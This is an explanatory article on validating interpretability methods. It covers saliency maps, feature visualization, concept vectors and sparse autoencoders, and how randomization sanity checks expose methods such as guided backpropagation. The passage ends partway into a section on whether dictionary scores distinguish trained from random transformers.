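# What Failed Vision Explanation Methods Teach about Validating Feature Dictionaries

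## What are these explanation methods, and what would it mean to validate one?

A neural network is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples. Training adjusts millions of numbers until the network can, for example, tell a fire engine from a bus, but people can't read the rule it learned directly from those numbers. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what such a network has learned. From about 2009 to 2018, its best-known methods explained image classifiers, networks that take a picture and return a score for each class on a fixed list. Some methods marked the important pixels of a photograph, others built synthetic images, and one found directions in a network's internal activity that stand for concepts such as "striped". Since 2023, much of the work has moved to language models, the networks behind chatbots, and to the sparse autoencoder,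 a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into a long list of features, each with a short description.

With both the older methods and the newer one, an explanation can look convincing without being true of the network, and there is seldom a known correct answer to compare it with. The possible checks depend on what each method computes.

### The parts of a network

A network is a stack of layers. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, write the whole stack as one nested formula, which for two layers comes to

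f(x) = W₂ φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂

Here x is the input as a list of numbers (for a colour photograph, three per pixel). The W's are tables of weights, the b's are constants, and φ is a function that acts on each number separately. φ is usually the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each number that a layer produces is the activation of one unit, or neuron. A layer's activations on one input form its activation vector, a point in a space with one dimension per unit. A direction in that space is a mixture of units in fixed proportions.

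Image classifiers of the period were mostly convolutional networks, which apply each small filter at every position in the image, so one filter's activations form a grid called a feature map. The last layer outputs one score per class. A language model takes a string of tokens (words or pieces of words), computes an activation vector for each one, and outputs a score for every possible next token.

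A gradient is a list of slopes. If the slope of the "fire engine" score with respect to some pixel is 3, raising that pixel by a tiny amount raises the score by about three times as much. Backpropagation computes all these slopes in one pass from the output back to the input. Training uses gradients with respect to the weights, while explanation methods hold the weights fixed and mostly use gradients with respect to the input.

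A randomly initialized network has the same layers as a trained one, but its weights are still the random values set before training. Although it classifies no better than chance, it has activations and gradients, so every method described below will run on it and return a result.

### Marking the pixels of one image

A saliency map is a picture that marks how much each pixel of one input matters to the network's output, by some method's reckoning. The simplest reckoning comes from a linear model, where the score for a class is S(x) = w·x + b. There the size of the weight wᵢ is the importance of pixel i. A deep network is not linear, but close to any one image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the gradient at the image. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, therefore took the absolute value of the gradient as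 their map:

Mᵢ = |∂S/∂xᵢ|

For colour pictures they kept the largest of the three channel values at each pixel.

A linear model also gives the product wᵢxᵢ, which is the amount pixel i adds to the score. The equivalent for a deep network is gradient times input, xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ. It is zero for any pixel whose value is zero, however large the gradient. The product came into use around the time *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) presented DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input. Wang and colleagues note that one version of layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that passes the output score back through the network layer by layer under fixed rules, gives the same product up to a scaling factor.

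Both quantities use the slope at the image itself, and a function can be flat there after having climbed on the way. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). It rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays level afterwards. At x = 2 the output is 1 and the gradient is 0, so the gradient gives x no share in the result. Their alternative, integrated gradients, averages the slope along the straight line from a baseline x′ (for images, usually an all-black one) to the input:

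IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The average slope is ½ and the distance is 2, so the attribution is their product, 1, which equals the rise in the output. In general, the attributions over all pixels add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the output on the image and on the baseline. In practice, a sum over about 20 to 300 points along the path approximates the integral.

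Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass instead. In ordinary backpropagation, a ReLU lets the signal through on the way back only if its own input x was positive on the way forward. The deconvolutional network, a slightly earlier method, ignores x and lets the signal through only if the signal itself is positive. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, imposed both conditions at once. With R for the signal that reaches the ReLU from above, the signal that leaves it is

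R · 1[x > 0] · 1[R > 0]

where 1[·] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The extra condition blocks the contribution of units that lower the activation under study, and the pictures come out sharp. They are not true gradients, as Springenberg and colleagues point out.

Grad-CAM works at the last convolutional layer, where the feature maps still have a spatial layout but already capture object parts. For a class with score y and feature maps Aₖ, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, average the gradient over all positions of each map to get one weight per map, then add up the weighted maps:

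αₖ = average over positions (i, j) of ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ)

The final ReLU keeps only evidence in favour of the class. The map was meant to be specific to that class, so that in a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map for "tiger cat" marks the cat. The map is coarse, 14 by 14 cells for VGG, a standard classifier of the time. To regain detail, Selvaraju and colleagues stretch it to the size of the image and multiply it pixel by pixel with the guided backpropagation picture. The result is called Guided Grad-CAM.

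### Building an image for one unit

A saliency map belongs to one photograph. Activation maximization needs no photograph at all. The idea is older than the saliency methods above: Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, set it out in a technical report of June 2009. Neuroscientists had long studied a brain cell by looking for its preferred stimuli, and Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, place the method in that tradition. With a(x) for the activation of the chosen unit on input x, the goal is

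x* = argmax over x of a(x)

The search starts from an initial image and repeats the step x ← x + η ∂a/∂x, where η sets the step size. Each step changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation. This is the same method used in training, except that the weights stay fixed and the input changes. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) explains that the search usually ends at a local maximum, an image whose activation no small change can raise. The resulting image is called a feature visualization.

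Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to whole classes in a 1,000-class network. They maximized S(x) − λ‖x‖², where S(x) is the raw class score and the second term discourages extreme pixel values. They used the raw score instead of the probability the network computes from it because the probability of one class can rise merely when the scores of the others fall.

### Finding a direction for a concept

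It is hard to tell from individual pixels whether stripes matter to the class "zebra". Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, let the user define the concept by example. The user collects pictures of striped things and a second set of random pictures, and runs both through the network. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets of activation vectors at a chosen layer. Its boundary is a hyperplane (a plane in many dimensions), and the concept activation vector, or CAV, is the vector v perpendicular to it, pointing towards the striped side. A small collection can be enough to fit a CAV; some of their experiments used 30 pictures from a search engine.

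With v in hand, the sensitivity of the class to the concept on one input is a directional derivative. Write h for the class score as a function of the layer's activations f(x). The sensitivity is then

∇h(f(x)) · v

or how fast the zebra score rises as the activations move towards "striped". The TCAV score, which comes with its own significance test, summarizes this sensitivity over all the images of a class.

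### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

Explaining each unit in turn is hard because many units have no single meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) mentions a unit in the vision network Inception v1 that is active on cat faces and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

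A leading hypothesis about the cause is superposition: a network represents more features than it has units, by giving each feature its own direction. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, so the extra ones must overlap, and overlapping features interfere. The interference does little harm if only a few features are active at a time. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, state the hypothesis as an equation for the activation vector,

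x = Σⱼ aⱼfⱼ

where the fⱼ are the feature directions, far more numerous than the dimensions of x, and almost all of the coefficients aⱼ are zero on any one input.

If that picture is right, the task is to find the directions from the activations alone. A feature dictionary is a proposed answer: a large set of learned directions, of which only a few are needed to rebuild any one activation vector. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the small network that researchers most often use to learn one. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, and Bricken and colleagues brought it to language models within weeks of each other in the autumn of 2023. It has two halves:

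encoder: z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

decoder: x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder turns the activation vector x into a much longer list z. The decoder tries to rebuild x from that list. Each column of W_dec is one direction of the dictionary, and the matching entry of z is the strength with which it is active. A dictionary feature is the two together, the direction and the rule for its strength. The equations in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) are still these. Training minimizes

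‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which adds to the loss for every active feature, and λ sets its weight relative to the first. Later designs enforce sparsity in other ways, and *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) compares them in a survey of 138 studies. TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest entries of z and sets the rest to zero, BatchTopK fixes the total number kept across a batch of inputs, and JumpReLU learns a threshold below which a feature counts as off.

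The usual measure of reconstruction is explained variance, which is one minus the ratio of the squared reconstruction error to the variance of the activations. It is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for a dictionary that does no better than always outputting the average activation vector.

Real dictionaries are large. Bricken and colleagues studied a layer of 512 units and trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors, though most of their analysis concerns one with 4,096. Korznikov and colleagues use 32 features per dimension, or 73,728 for the language model Gemma-2-2B and 131,072 for Llama-3-8B. They set the average number of features active per token to between 80 and 320, so well over 99 per cent of the dictionary is inactive on a typical token.

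### How features get their names

SAE training uses no labels. It produces a dictionary of directions that someone has to name afterwards, whereas a CAV is a direction found for a concept named in advance. The obvious way to name a feature is to run a large body of text through the network, collect the passages on which the feature is most active, and look at what they have in common. Bricken and colleagues describe features for DNA sequences, Hebrew, and Arabic script.

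Nobody can read passages for 100,000 features, so researchers have another language model do it. Cunningham and colleagues follow a procedure that Bills and colleagues at OpenAI published earlier in 2023 for single neurons. They take a 64-token fragment from each of 50,000 lines of web text and record the feature's activation on every token as a whole number from 0 to 10. They then give GPT-4 five of the 20 fragments with the highest activations, along with the numbers, and ask when the feature is active. They use GPT-4's answer as the feature's description.

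To score the description, they have a second model, GPT-3.5, use it to predict the feature's activations on ten further fragments. The feature is highly active on five of these fragments, and the other five are random. The auto-interpretability score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations over these 640 tokens. A perfect description would score 1, and an unhelpful one would score about 0. Among the first five features of one of their dictionaries, "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, "legal terms and court case references" 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" −0.11. Every feature with enough active examples gets a fluent description, so only the score shows which descriptions help predict activations.

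The procedure varies between papers, so the meaning of the score does too. Bricken and colleagues had the language model Claude write a description of each feature from examples across the whole range of its activity. Claude then used the description to predict activations on 60 snippets of nine tokens each, and the predictions were scored by rank correlation. They also tested whether Claude could tell, from the description alone, if a feature makes a given token more likely to come next. Claude was right 74 per cent of the time for dictionary features and 58 per cent for ordinary neurons, against 50 per cent for guessing.

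### Four things an explanation can claim

Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an experiment that would validate an attribution method when they designed integrated gradients. Altering the pixels with the highest attributions and measuring the drop in the class score is an unreliable test, because the score may drop only because the altered image is unlike anything in the training data. They found no way to separate the effects of altered data from those of a faulty network or a faulty attribution method. They therefore relied on axioms, such as the rule that two networks with identical outputs on every input must get identical attributions.

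Another approach is to specify what an explanation is supposed to be right about, since different claims need different tests. Lamsiyah and colleagues distinguish between such claims for SAEs, and the vision literature adds a more basic distinction.

That basic claim is dependence, meaning that the explanation depends on what the network learned. Training stores its results in the weights, so an explanation of those results ought to change when the weights do. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, describe this in terms of invariances. Every explanation method has an output that some changes to the network or the data don't affect, and a user should reject the method if the task requires sensitivity to those changes. For example, someone debugging a network cannot use a picture that stays the same whatever the weights are. Dictionaries raise a slightly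 different issue because activations reflect the text as well as the network, and Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that features could in theory capture structure in the text alone. The natural test of dependence is a randomization test, which runs the method on a scrambled or untrained network and compares the results. Passing this test does not show that a method explains anything, since even a barcode printed from the network's weights would change whenever they did.

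A description of a unit or feature is a claim about when it is active, and the auto-interpretability score tests that claim. Lamsiyah and colleagues rank a label based on selected activating examples as weak evidence, correct predictions on unseen active and inactive examples as better, and correct predictions on near misses, chosen to expose errors in the description, as better still. The Arabic-script feature is an example of good evidence, since Arabic text makes up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the feature is active. None of this evidence shows whether the feature affects what the network does. The SAE is trained on one layer's activations without access to later layers, so a feature can follow Arabic script closely even if nothing later in the network uses it.

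Use is therefore a separate claim, that the network relies on what the explanation names to produce its output. For saliency maps, this claim is about pixels. For features, the standard evidence comes from an intervention, either ablation, which removes a feature's contribution and measures how the output changes, or steering, which adds or strengthens the feature. When Bricken and colleagues ablated the Arabic-script feature, the network got worse at predicting Arabic characters. Evidence of use doesn't confirm the feature's description, however, because pushing activations along some direction can change the output strikingly even if ordinary inputs never push them there, and the change alone doesn't reveal which inputs would.

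The last claim is usefulness, meaning that the explanation helps someone do a task. It should be compared with other ways of doing the same task. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite LangSAE, a system that removes information about language from numerical representations of texts so that search works better across languages. Its success is measured by search results, and it would still be a success if the original network did not use the features involved.

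The same gap appeared early with saliency maps, which Simonyan and colleagues used to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 competition. Their network was trained without boxes, and the boxes were wrong on 46.4 per cent of the test images, against 29.9 per cent for the winner, which had trained on boxes. This is good evidence that the maps help to find objects, but it doesn't establish that they show what the network relied on, because a classifier may rely on an object's surroundings. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a cabbage butterfly, for which integrated gradients also marked the leaf it sat on. If the network did rely on the leaf, a map that marked only the butterfly would locate it better but describe the network less accurately.

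## Why did some saliency maps stay the same when the network was scrambled?

In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues ran randomization tests on the most popular saliency methods of the time, scrambling a network and checking whether its explanations changed. Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed as expected. The maps from guided backpropagation, which were among the sharpest, hardly changed until the scrambling reached the lower layers.

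### How the tests work

In the main test, cascading randomization, the experimenter replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down to the input, until no trained weights are left. After each step, the experimenter makes a new map of the same image. A variant randomizes each layer on its own and keeps the trained weights everywhere else, to show whether the map depends on that layer.

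In a further test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 7, and trained a network on them. The network could only memorize these labels. It reached more than 95 per cent accuracy on the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. A map that reflects how images relate to labels should look different for this network than for one trained on the true labels.

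Adebayo and colleagues mainly studied Inception v3, a classifier for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They scrambled it in 17 steps. They also used small networks, some convolutional and some fully connected (every unit in a layer receives input from every unit in the layer before). These networks classified images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. The researchers ran the label test only on these two small datasets.

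They judged similarity by eye and with numbers. Spearman rank correlation orders the pixels of each map by importance and compares the two orders, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. They computed it once on the signed values and once on the absolute values, and this choice greatly affected the results. For the photographs, they added two measures from image processing. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows, and the other measure compares the directions of the edges in the two maps. To check the scale, they compared the gradient maps of 50 photographs with pure noise, and every measure averaged within 0.002 of zero.

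### Maps that look like edge drawings

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed the scrambling test. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which takes its fine detail from guided backpropagation, failed both that test and the label test.

The first version of the paper went further, wrongly reporting that guided backpropagation did not respond to the weights at all. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) confirmed a bug in the code, and Adebayo and colleagues posted a correction. Scrambling the upper layers leaves the guided backpropagation map nearly unchanged, while scrambling the lower layers distorts it. Even when every weight is random, the map still closely resembles the input photograph.

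The corrected result is still damaging because the last layer turns the network's features into separate scores for "cat" and "dog". A saliency map that stays the same when that layer is scrambled can't explain why the network scored one higher than the other.

Adebayo and colleagues compared the failing methods to an edge detector, an image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness. An edge detector uses no training and no network, but its output looks very similar to some saliency maps and can seem to explain a classification. In a photograph of a bird, many of the strongest edges lie on the bird, so a viewer who sees those edges highlighted may conclude that the network used the bird to classify the image.

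Convolution accounts for part of the resemblance. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a very small network that slides one 3 × 3 filter w over a grey image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The gradient at pixel (i, j) is

∂l/∂x(i, j) = Σₖ Σₘ a(i+k, j+m) · w(k, m)

where k and m run from −1 to 1, and a equals 1 where the ReLU is on and 0 where it is off. In an evenly lit region the ReLUs around every pixel are all on or all off, so every pixel gets the same value. At an edge some are on and some are off, and the value changes. The outline of the object therefore appears in the map even if the filter is random.

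### When the outline survives but the signs do not

After the network was scrambled, the maps from gradient times input and integrated gradients looked much the same, but the signs of their attributions became random.

Suppose a linear model with trained weights (2, −1, 3, 1) receives the input (0, 0, 9, 8). Because the model is linear and the baseline is all black, both methods multiply each pixel by its weight, which gives (0, 0, 27, 8). Replacing the weights with the random values (−1, 2, −2, 1.5) changes the attributions to (0, 0, −18, 12).

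| Map | Trained weights | Random weights | Rank correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient, absolute values | (2, 1, 3, 1) | (1, 2, 2, 1.5) | 0.06 |
| Gradient times input, absolute values | (0, 0, 27, 8) | (0, 0, 18, 12) | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input, signed | (0, 0, 27, 8) | (0, 0, −18, 12) | −0.33 |

The two black pixels stay at zero whatever the weights are, so the map still shows the outline of the bright region. If the map shows absolute values, as saliency maps often do, the pixels rank in the same order for the trained and random models. If the map keeps the signs, the third pixel is the strongest evidence for the class in the trained model but evidence against it in the random one. The attributions add up to each model's output, which is 35 for the trained model and −6 for the random one.

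Researchers argued over this effect before the full study appeared. An earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), had reported that random and trained networks produce similar explanations, both visually and quantitatively. Two of the inventors of integrated gradients, Sundararajan and Taly (2018), objected in a short reply, *A Note about*. They pointed out that nearly 80 per cent of the pixels in a typical MNIST digit are black, and that shared zeros inflate a rank correlation. Two lists of random positive numbers have a rank correlation above 0.8 if half the entries in each are replaced with zeros in the same places.

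Sundararajan and Taly then repeated the measurement on 50 digits. When they left out the black pixels, the correlation for integrated gradients fell to about 0.4 as soon as the output layer was randomized. It stayed there because the method multiplies by brightness, so bright pixels tend to get large values whatever the weights are. Multiplying the same digit by two unrelated sets of random numbers gives results that correlate at 0.42 on average. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to 0 even with the black pixels included. They claimed only that this experiment had not shown integrated gradients to be untrustworthy. The full study addressed the objection and reported correlations with and without signs.

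*Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) tested this explanation by leaving out the multiplication by the input. On an Inception network, integrated gradients without the input factor looked random from about the third step of the cascade, and their SSIM with the original map was roughly half that of the usual version. For BERT, a language model trained to judge whether film reviews are positive, the factor made little difference, and the explanations changed as soon as the scrambling began. A language model receives each word as a long list of numbers, and researchers usually add up the attributions over that list, so positive and negative values cancel. The image results come from one photograph and a check on ten, but they agree with the arithmetic above.

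Integrated gradients therefore do depend on the network, though a viewer who sees only absolute values may not be able to tell. Dropping the input factor makes the dependence visible, but the attributions then no longer add up to the change in the output.

### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

Guided backpropagation multiplies by nothing, so its failure needs another explanation. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, found one by studying a network with random weights. It has a single layer of filters w₁, …, w_N, a ReLU, and a last layer that adds up the results to get the class scores. Each filter sees only a small patch y of the image. Write Vᵢ for the weight that connects filter i at that patch to the chosen class score. The patch's part of the ordinary gradient is

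Σᵢ Vᵢ · wᵢ · 1[wᵢ·y > 0]

The indicator keeps only the filters that the patch switches on. Guided backpropagation also discards negative signals on the way back, which changes one factor:

Σᵢ max(Vᵢ, 0) · wᵢ · 1[wᵢ·y > 0]

Every filter left in the second sum has a positive weight and points to the same side as the patch, because its product with y is positive. Suppose the patch is (1, 0) and it switches on the filters (0.7, 0.7), (1, 0) and (0.7, −0.7). If all three weights are 1, the sum is (2.4, 0), a brighter copy of the patch. If the weights are 1, −1 and −1, the ordinary gradient is (−1, 1.4), which points away from the patch. Guided backpropagation drops the two negative terms and returns (0.7, 0.7), which is still on the patch's side. With hundreds of filters, the sideways components average out and the sum comes close to a multiple of y. When this happens at every patch, the results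 together form the input image.

The ordinary gradient has no such bias, because positive and negative weights are equally common in a random network, and their terms cancel into noise. (In the one-filter network above, every position enters the final sum with weight +1, so there are no negative signals to discard. That is why even the ordinary gradient draws outlines there.)

Small filters make the image easy to recover. Nie and colleagues calculate that about a thousand filters of 3 × 3 pixels in three colours are enough for an accurate copy. In their experiments, 64 filters gave a better copy than a fully connected layer with 70,000 units, each of which takes the whole image as input.

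Training changes the result less than one might expect. The first layer of a trained classifier responds mostly to edges, so patches without edges drop out, and higher layers filter out some of the rest. This leaves a partial copy of the image that is nearly the same for every class. Nie and colleagues found that in the 16-layer network VGG-16, the units of the first fully connected layer all send back almost the same picture, so the way later layers combine these pictures hardly affects the result.

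They checked this in several ways. For 10,000 ImageNet images, they compared the maps for two randomly chosen classes, and the gradient maps differed far more than the guided backpropagation maps did. They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a "busby" (a fur hat). The gradient map changed a lot, while the guided backpropagation map barely changed. They then loaded trained weights into VGG-16 from the bottom up. The guided backpropagation map kept changing until all the convolutional layers were loaded, but loading the fully connected layers after that made no visible difference. The corrected version of the randomization test shows the same pattern.

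Sixt and colleagues found the same insensitivity in a family of methods that alter the backward pass, including the deconvolutional network and several common versions of layer-wise relevance propagation. Many of these methods pass back only positive contributions, which amounts to multiplying by a matrix of non-negative numbers at each layer. Multiplying by many such matrices turns almost every starting vector toward the same direction. For example, if each layer's matrix has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), three layers turn (1, 0) for "cat" into (14, 13) and (0, 1) for "dog" into (13, 14). A map shows only relative sizes, so the two would look practically identical. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, one of these methods applied to VGG-16 produced maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" that were indistinguishable by eye.

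Sixt and colleagues found that DeepLIFT was the only method with an altered backward pass that was sensitive to the later layers. DeepLIFT lets positive and negative contributions influence each other. Methods that use the true gradient, such as integrated gradients, are also sensitive to the later layers.

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, extend the argument of Nie and colleagues to other methods of this family and to a wider range of random weights, but they view the methods more favorably. They interpret the maps as showing which input information reaches the decision, not how much each pixel mattered. On that interpretation, guided backpropagation shows what the network's lower layers let through, though it still does not tell a user why the network preferred one class.

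### Does the verdict depend on the task?

An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a correct map for a trained network should highlight the digit, and a random network's map may highlight it too. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that similarity between the two maps is then not evidence for or against the method. ImageNet photographs have the same problem to a lesser degree, since most show a single object near the centre. In causal inference terms, the task is a confounder because it determines both what the trained network learns to detect and which images the experimenter compares.

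They therefore built tasks in which the correct saliency map differs from the one an untrained network would produce. In the first, they deleted the bottom half of about one in two digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from halved ones. In the second, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. Both reached 99 per cent accuracy. In the third, they pasted together pairs of small ImageNet pictures, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one picture in each pair determined the label. A network reached about 77 per cent accuracy on this task.

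In each case, the maps from the trained networks differed visibly from the random ones. On the pairs, guided backpropagation marked only the picture that mattered when applied to the trained network. It marked both pictures when applied to an untrained network or to an ImageNet network without the extra training. The ordinary gradient did equally well. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the randomization test gives no reason to prefer one method to the other, and that its condition may be too weak to distinguish between methods at all.

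These results fit the theory better than they first seem to. A network trained to ignore baboons can learn to filter them out in its convolutional layers, and guided backpropagation depends on those layers. Yona and Greenfeld compared separate networks. They did not compare the maps for two competing classes in one trained network, which Nie and colleagues had found the method could not tell apart. Yona and Greenfeld's evidence also consists mainly of example pictures, but it refutes the broad claim that guided backpropagation shows only the photograph.

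The test results depend on the network as well as the task. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, ran the tests on three systems that find and label objects in photographs. They scored the maps for 15 detections by features such as whether texture and intensity changed under randomization. On one system, EfficientDet-D0, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients both got the top score of 7. On another, Faster R-CNN, integrated gradients got 5 and guided backpropagation only 1. Guided backpropagation did better on EfficientDet-D0 because that system has no ReLUs. The method changes the backward pass only at ReLUs, so without them it is the same as the ordinary gradient.

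### Noise passes, and a scrambled network keeps some of its habits

Occlusion testing seems to favour the methods that fail the randomization test. The experimenter blurs the regions that a map marks as most important and measures how far the class score falls. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) did this with 1,000 ImageNet images in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, which the randomization test had favoured.

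Binder and colleagues trace part of the conflict to SSIM. One factor in its formula is

(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a window, σ_AB is their covariance and C₂ is a small constant. If a map is pure noise, its covariance with any other map is about zero, and so is the whole factor. A method that printed random dots would therefore get the best possible score. The calibration by Adebayo and colleagues, in which noise came out near zero on every measure, shows that the problem isn't limited to SSIM. It affects real methods because the gradients of deep ReLU networks look much like noise. A low similarity may mean that a map depends closely on the weights, or only that it is a noisy map.

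Cascading randomization also starts at the top of the network, so the lower layers still compute their trained features until it reaches them, and strongly active units tend to contribute most to the next layer. Suppose two equal-sized groups of units feed into a unit with random weights, and every activation in the strong group is at least ten times every activation in the weak group. By a theorem of Binder and colleagues, if the strong group's total contribution is positive, the chance that the weak group's contribution exceeds it is only about 3 per cent. Image regions with strong activations are therefore likely to stay important after the scrambling, and an accurate map should still highlight them.

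Many modern networks have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues scrambled one late layer of ResNet-34, which has them, the class scores before and after remained strongly correlated. The saliency map also barely changed, which was the correct result given that correlation.

The objections also have limits. The argument about strong activations applies to the part of the cascade where trained layers remain below the randomized ones, but not once every weight is random. It also doesn't apply to the comparison of two classes in one intact network, where no weights are random. An edge detector might do rather well in an occlusion test that blurs the image, because blurring removes edges, but the comparison did not include an edge detector. Binder and colleagues accept that occlusion makes images unlike any the network has seen. Other researchers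 have tried to solve this problem by removing the pixels and retraining the network.

They also accept that scrambling the weights should change the explanation. They advise using the test only to decide whether a method passes, not to rank the methods that do.

### What a failure rules out and what a pass is worth

A method that fails under these conditions is unsuitable for any job that needs information from the part of the network its output doesn't reflect. For example, explaining why a classifier confused two breeds of dog requires information from the layers that separate the breeds, and guided backpropagation provides almost no information about those layers. It may still help show which edges the lower layers respond to. Sixt and colleagues make a similar point about brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, where local, low-level features may be enough to predict the illness.

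Passing these tests is much weaker evidence than failing them. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the full study, described the tests as useful initial checks that could not serve as an ultimate measure of quality. A method can also be modified to pass. Gupta and Arora (2019) compute a map for every class, make the classes compete for each pixel, and delete from each class's map the pixels it loses. This step helps existing methods pass. It may well improve them too, since according to the theory many of them fail to capture differences between classes, but the better test result does not show that the network used the remaining pixels.

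Researchers still run the test and have applied it to sparse autoencoders, but recent users choose their measures more carefully. *Playing the network backward* (2026), a paper on a new attribution method, reports rank correlation and edge directions but omits SSIM because of the criticism by Binder and colleagues.

The choice of similarity measure can determine whether a method passes the randomization test. Cosine similarity is a poor measure for smooth maps without negative values, because it is high for almost any two of them. *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a study of a compact classifier for medical images, compared the maps that the network itself produces before and after full randomization. Their cosine similarity was 0.96, which looks like a clear failure, but the overlap between the most important tenths of the two maps fell to 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance.

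*FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop disease detection, applied the test to 40 images of apple leaves. The rank correlation for Grad-CAM fell to 0.39 when only the classifier layer was randomized, and to between 0.15 and 0.18 once the scrambling reached the middle and early layers. For SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image, the correlation was still 0.81 after the last feature layer was also randomized, and it fell to between 0.20 and 0.32 only when the scrambling reached earlier layers. SmoothGrad was also better than Grad-CAM at locating the diseased spots on the leaves, but because much of its map comes from the structure of the image, this is weak evidence that the network used those spots.

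## Can dictionary scores tell a trained network from a random one?

Researchers can also run the randomization test on feature dictionaries. A saliency method has no trained parts of its own, but a sparse autoencoder learns its directions from data, so researchers can randomize either the network or the dictionary. They can train an ordinary dictionary on a random network, or a partly random dictionary on an ordinary network. Both are null models, which are comparison systems known to lack what the explanation is supposed to reveal. A random network contains no learned concepts, and a dictionary with random directions has not discovered the directions the network uses. If a null model scores as well as the real system, a high score is not evidence of what the null model lacks.

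### A trained dictionary on a random network

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, used Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion weights. Pythia is a family of openly published transformers, the design behind most current language models. Each layer of a transformer adds its result to a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. They trained TopK dictionaries to reconstruct this vector, using 100 million tokens of text. The dictionaries had 64 features per dimension of the vector, with 32 active per token.

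The comparison covered five versions of each model:

- the trained model;
- the model before any training, which the makers of Pythia had published;
- a re-randomized model, in which Gaussian random numbers replace the entries of every weight matrix but keep that matrix's mean and variance;
- a re-randomized model that keeps the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input, and the matching weights at the output;
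- a noise control, which is the trained model with a fresh random vector in place of the embedding every time a token occurs.

Heap and colleagues drew 100 features at random from each dictionary. A language model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights, wrote a description of each feature. It then received passages with certain tokens marked and judged from the description whether those tokens activate the feature. The auto-interpretability score here is the probability that the model rates a correctly marked passage above a wrongly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1.

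On the largest model, the results for the trained network and the three random ones overlapped, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. Explained variance was also broadly more similar between the trained and random networks than between either and the noise control. The pattern held with other dictionary sizes and, on the models where Heap and colleagues tried it, with ten times as much training text. For the model with a billion weights, they also trained a crude dictionary with 2 features per dimension and 4 active per token. It explained much less of the variance than the full-sized dictionaries, but its features got about the same auto-interpretability scores.

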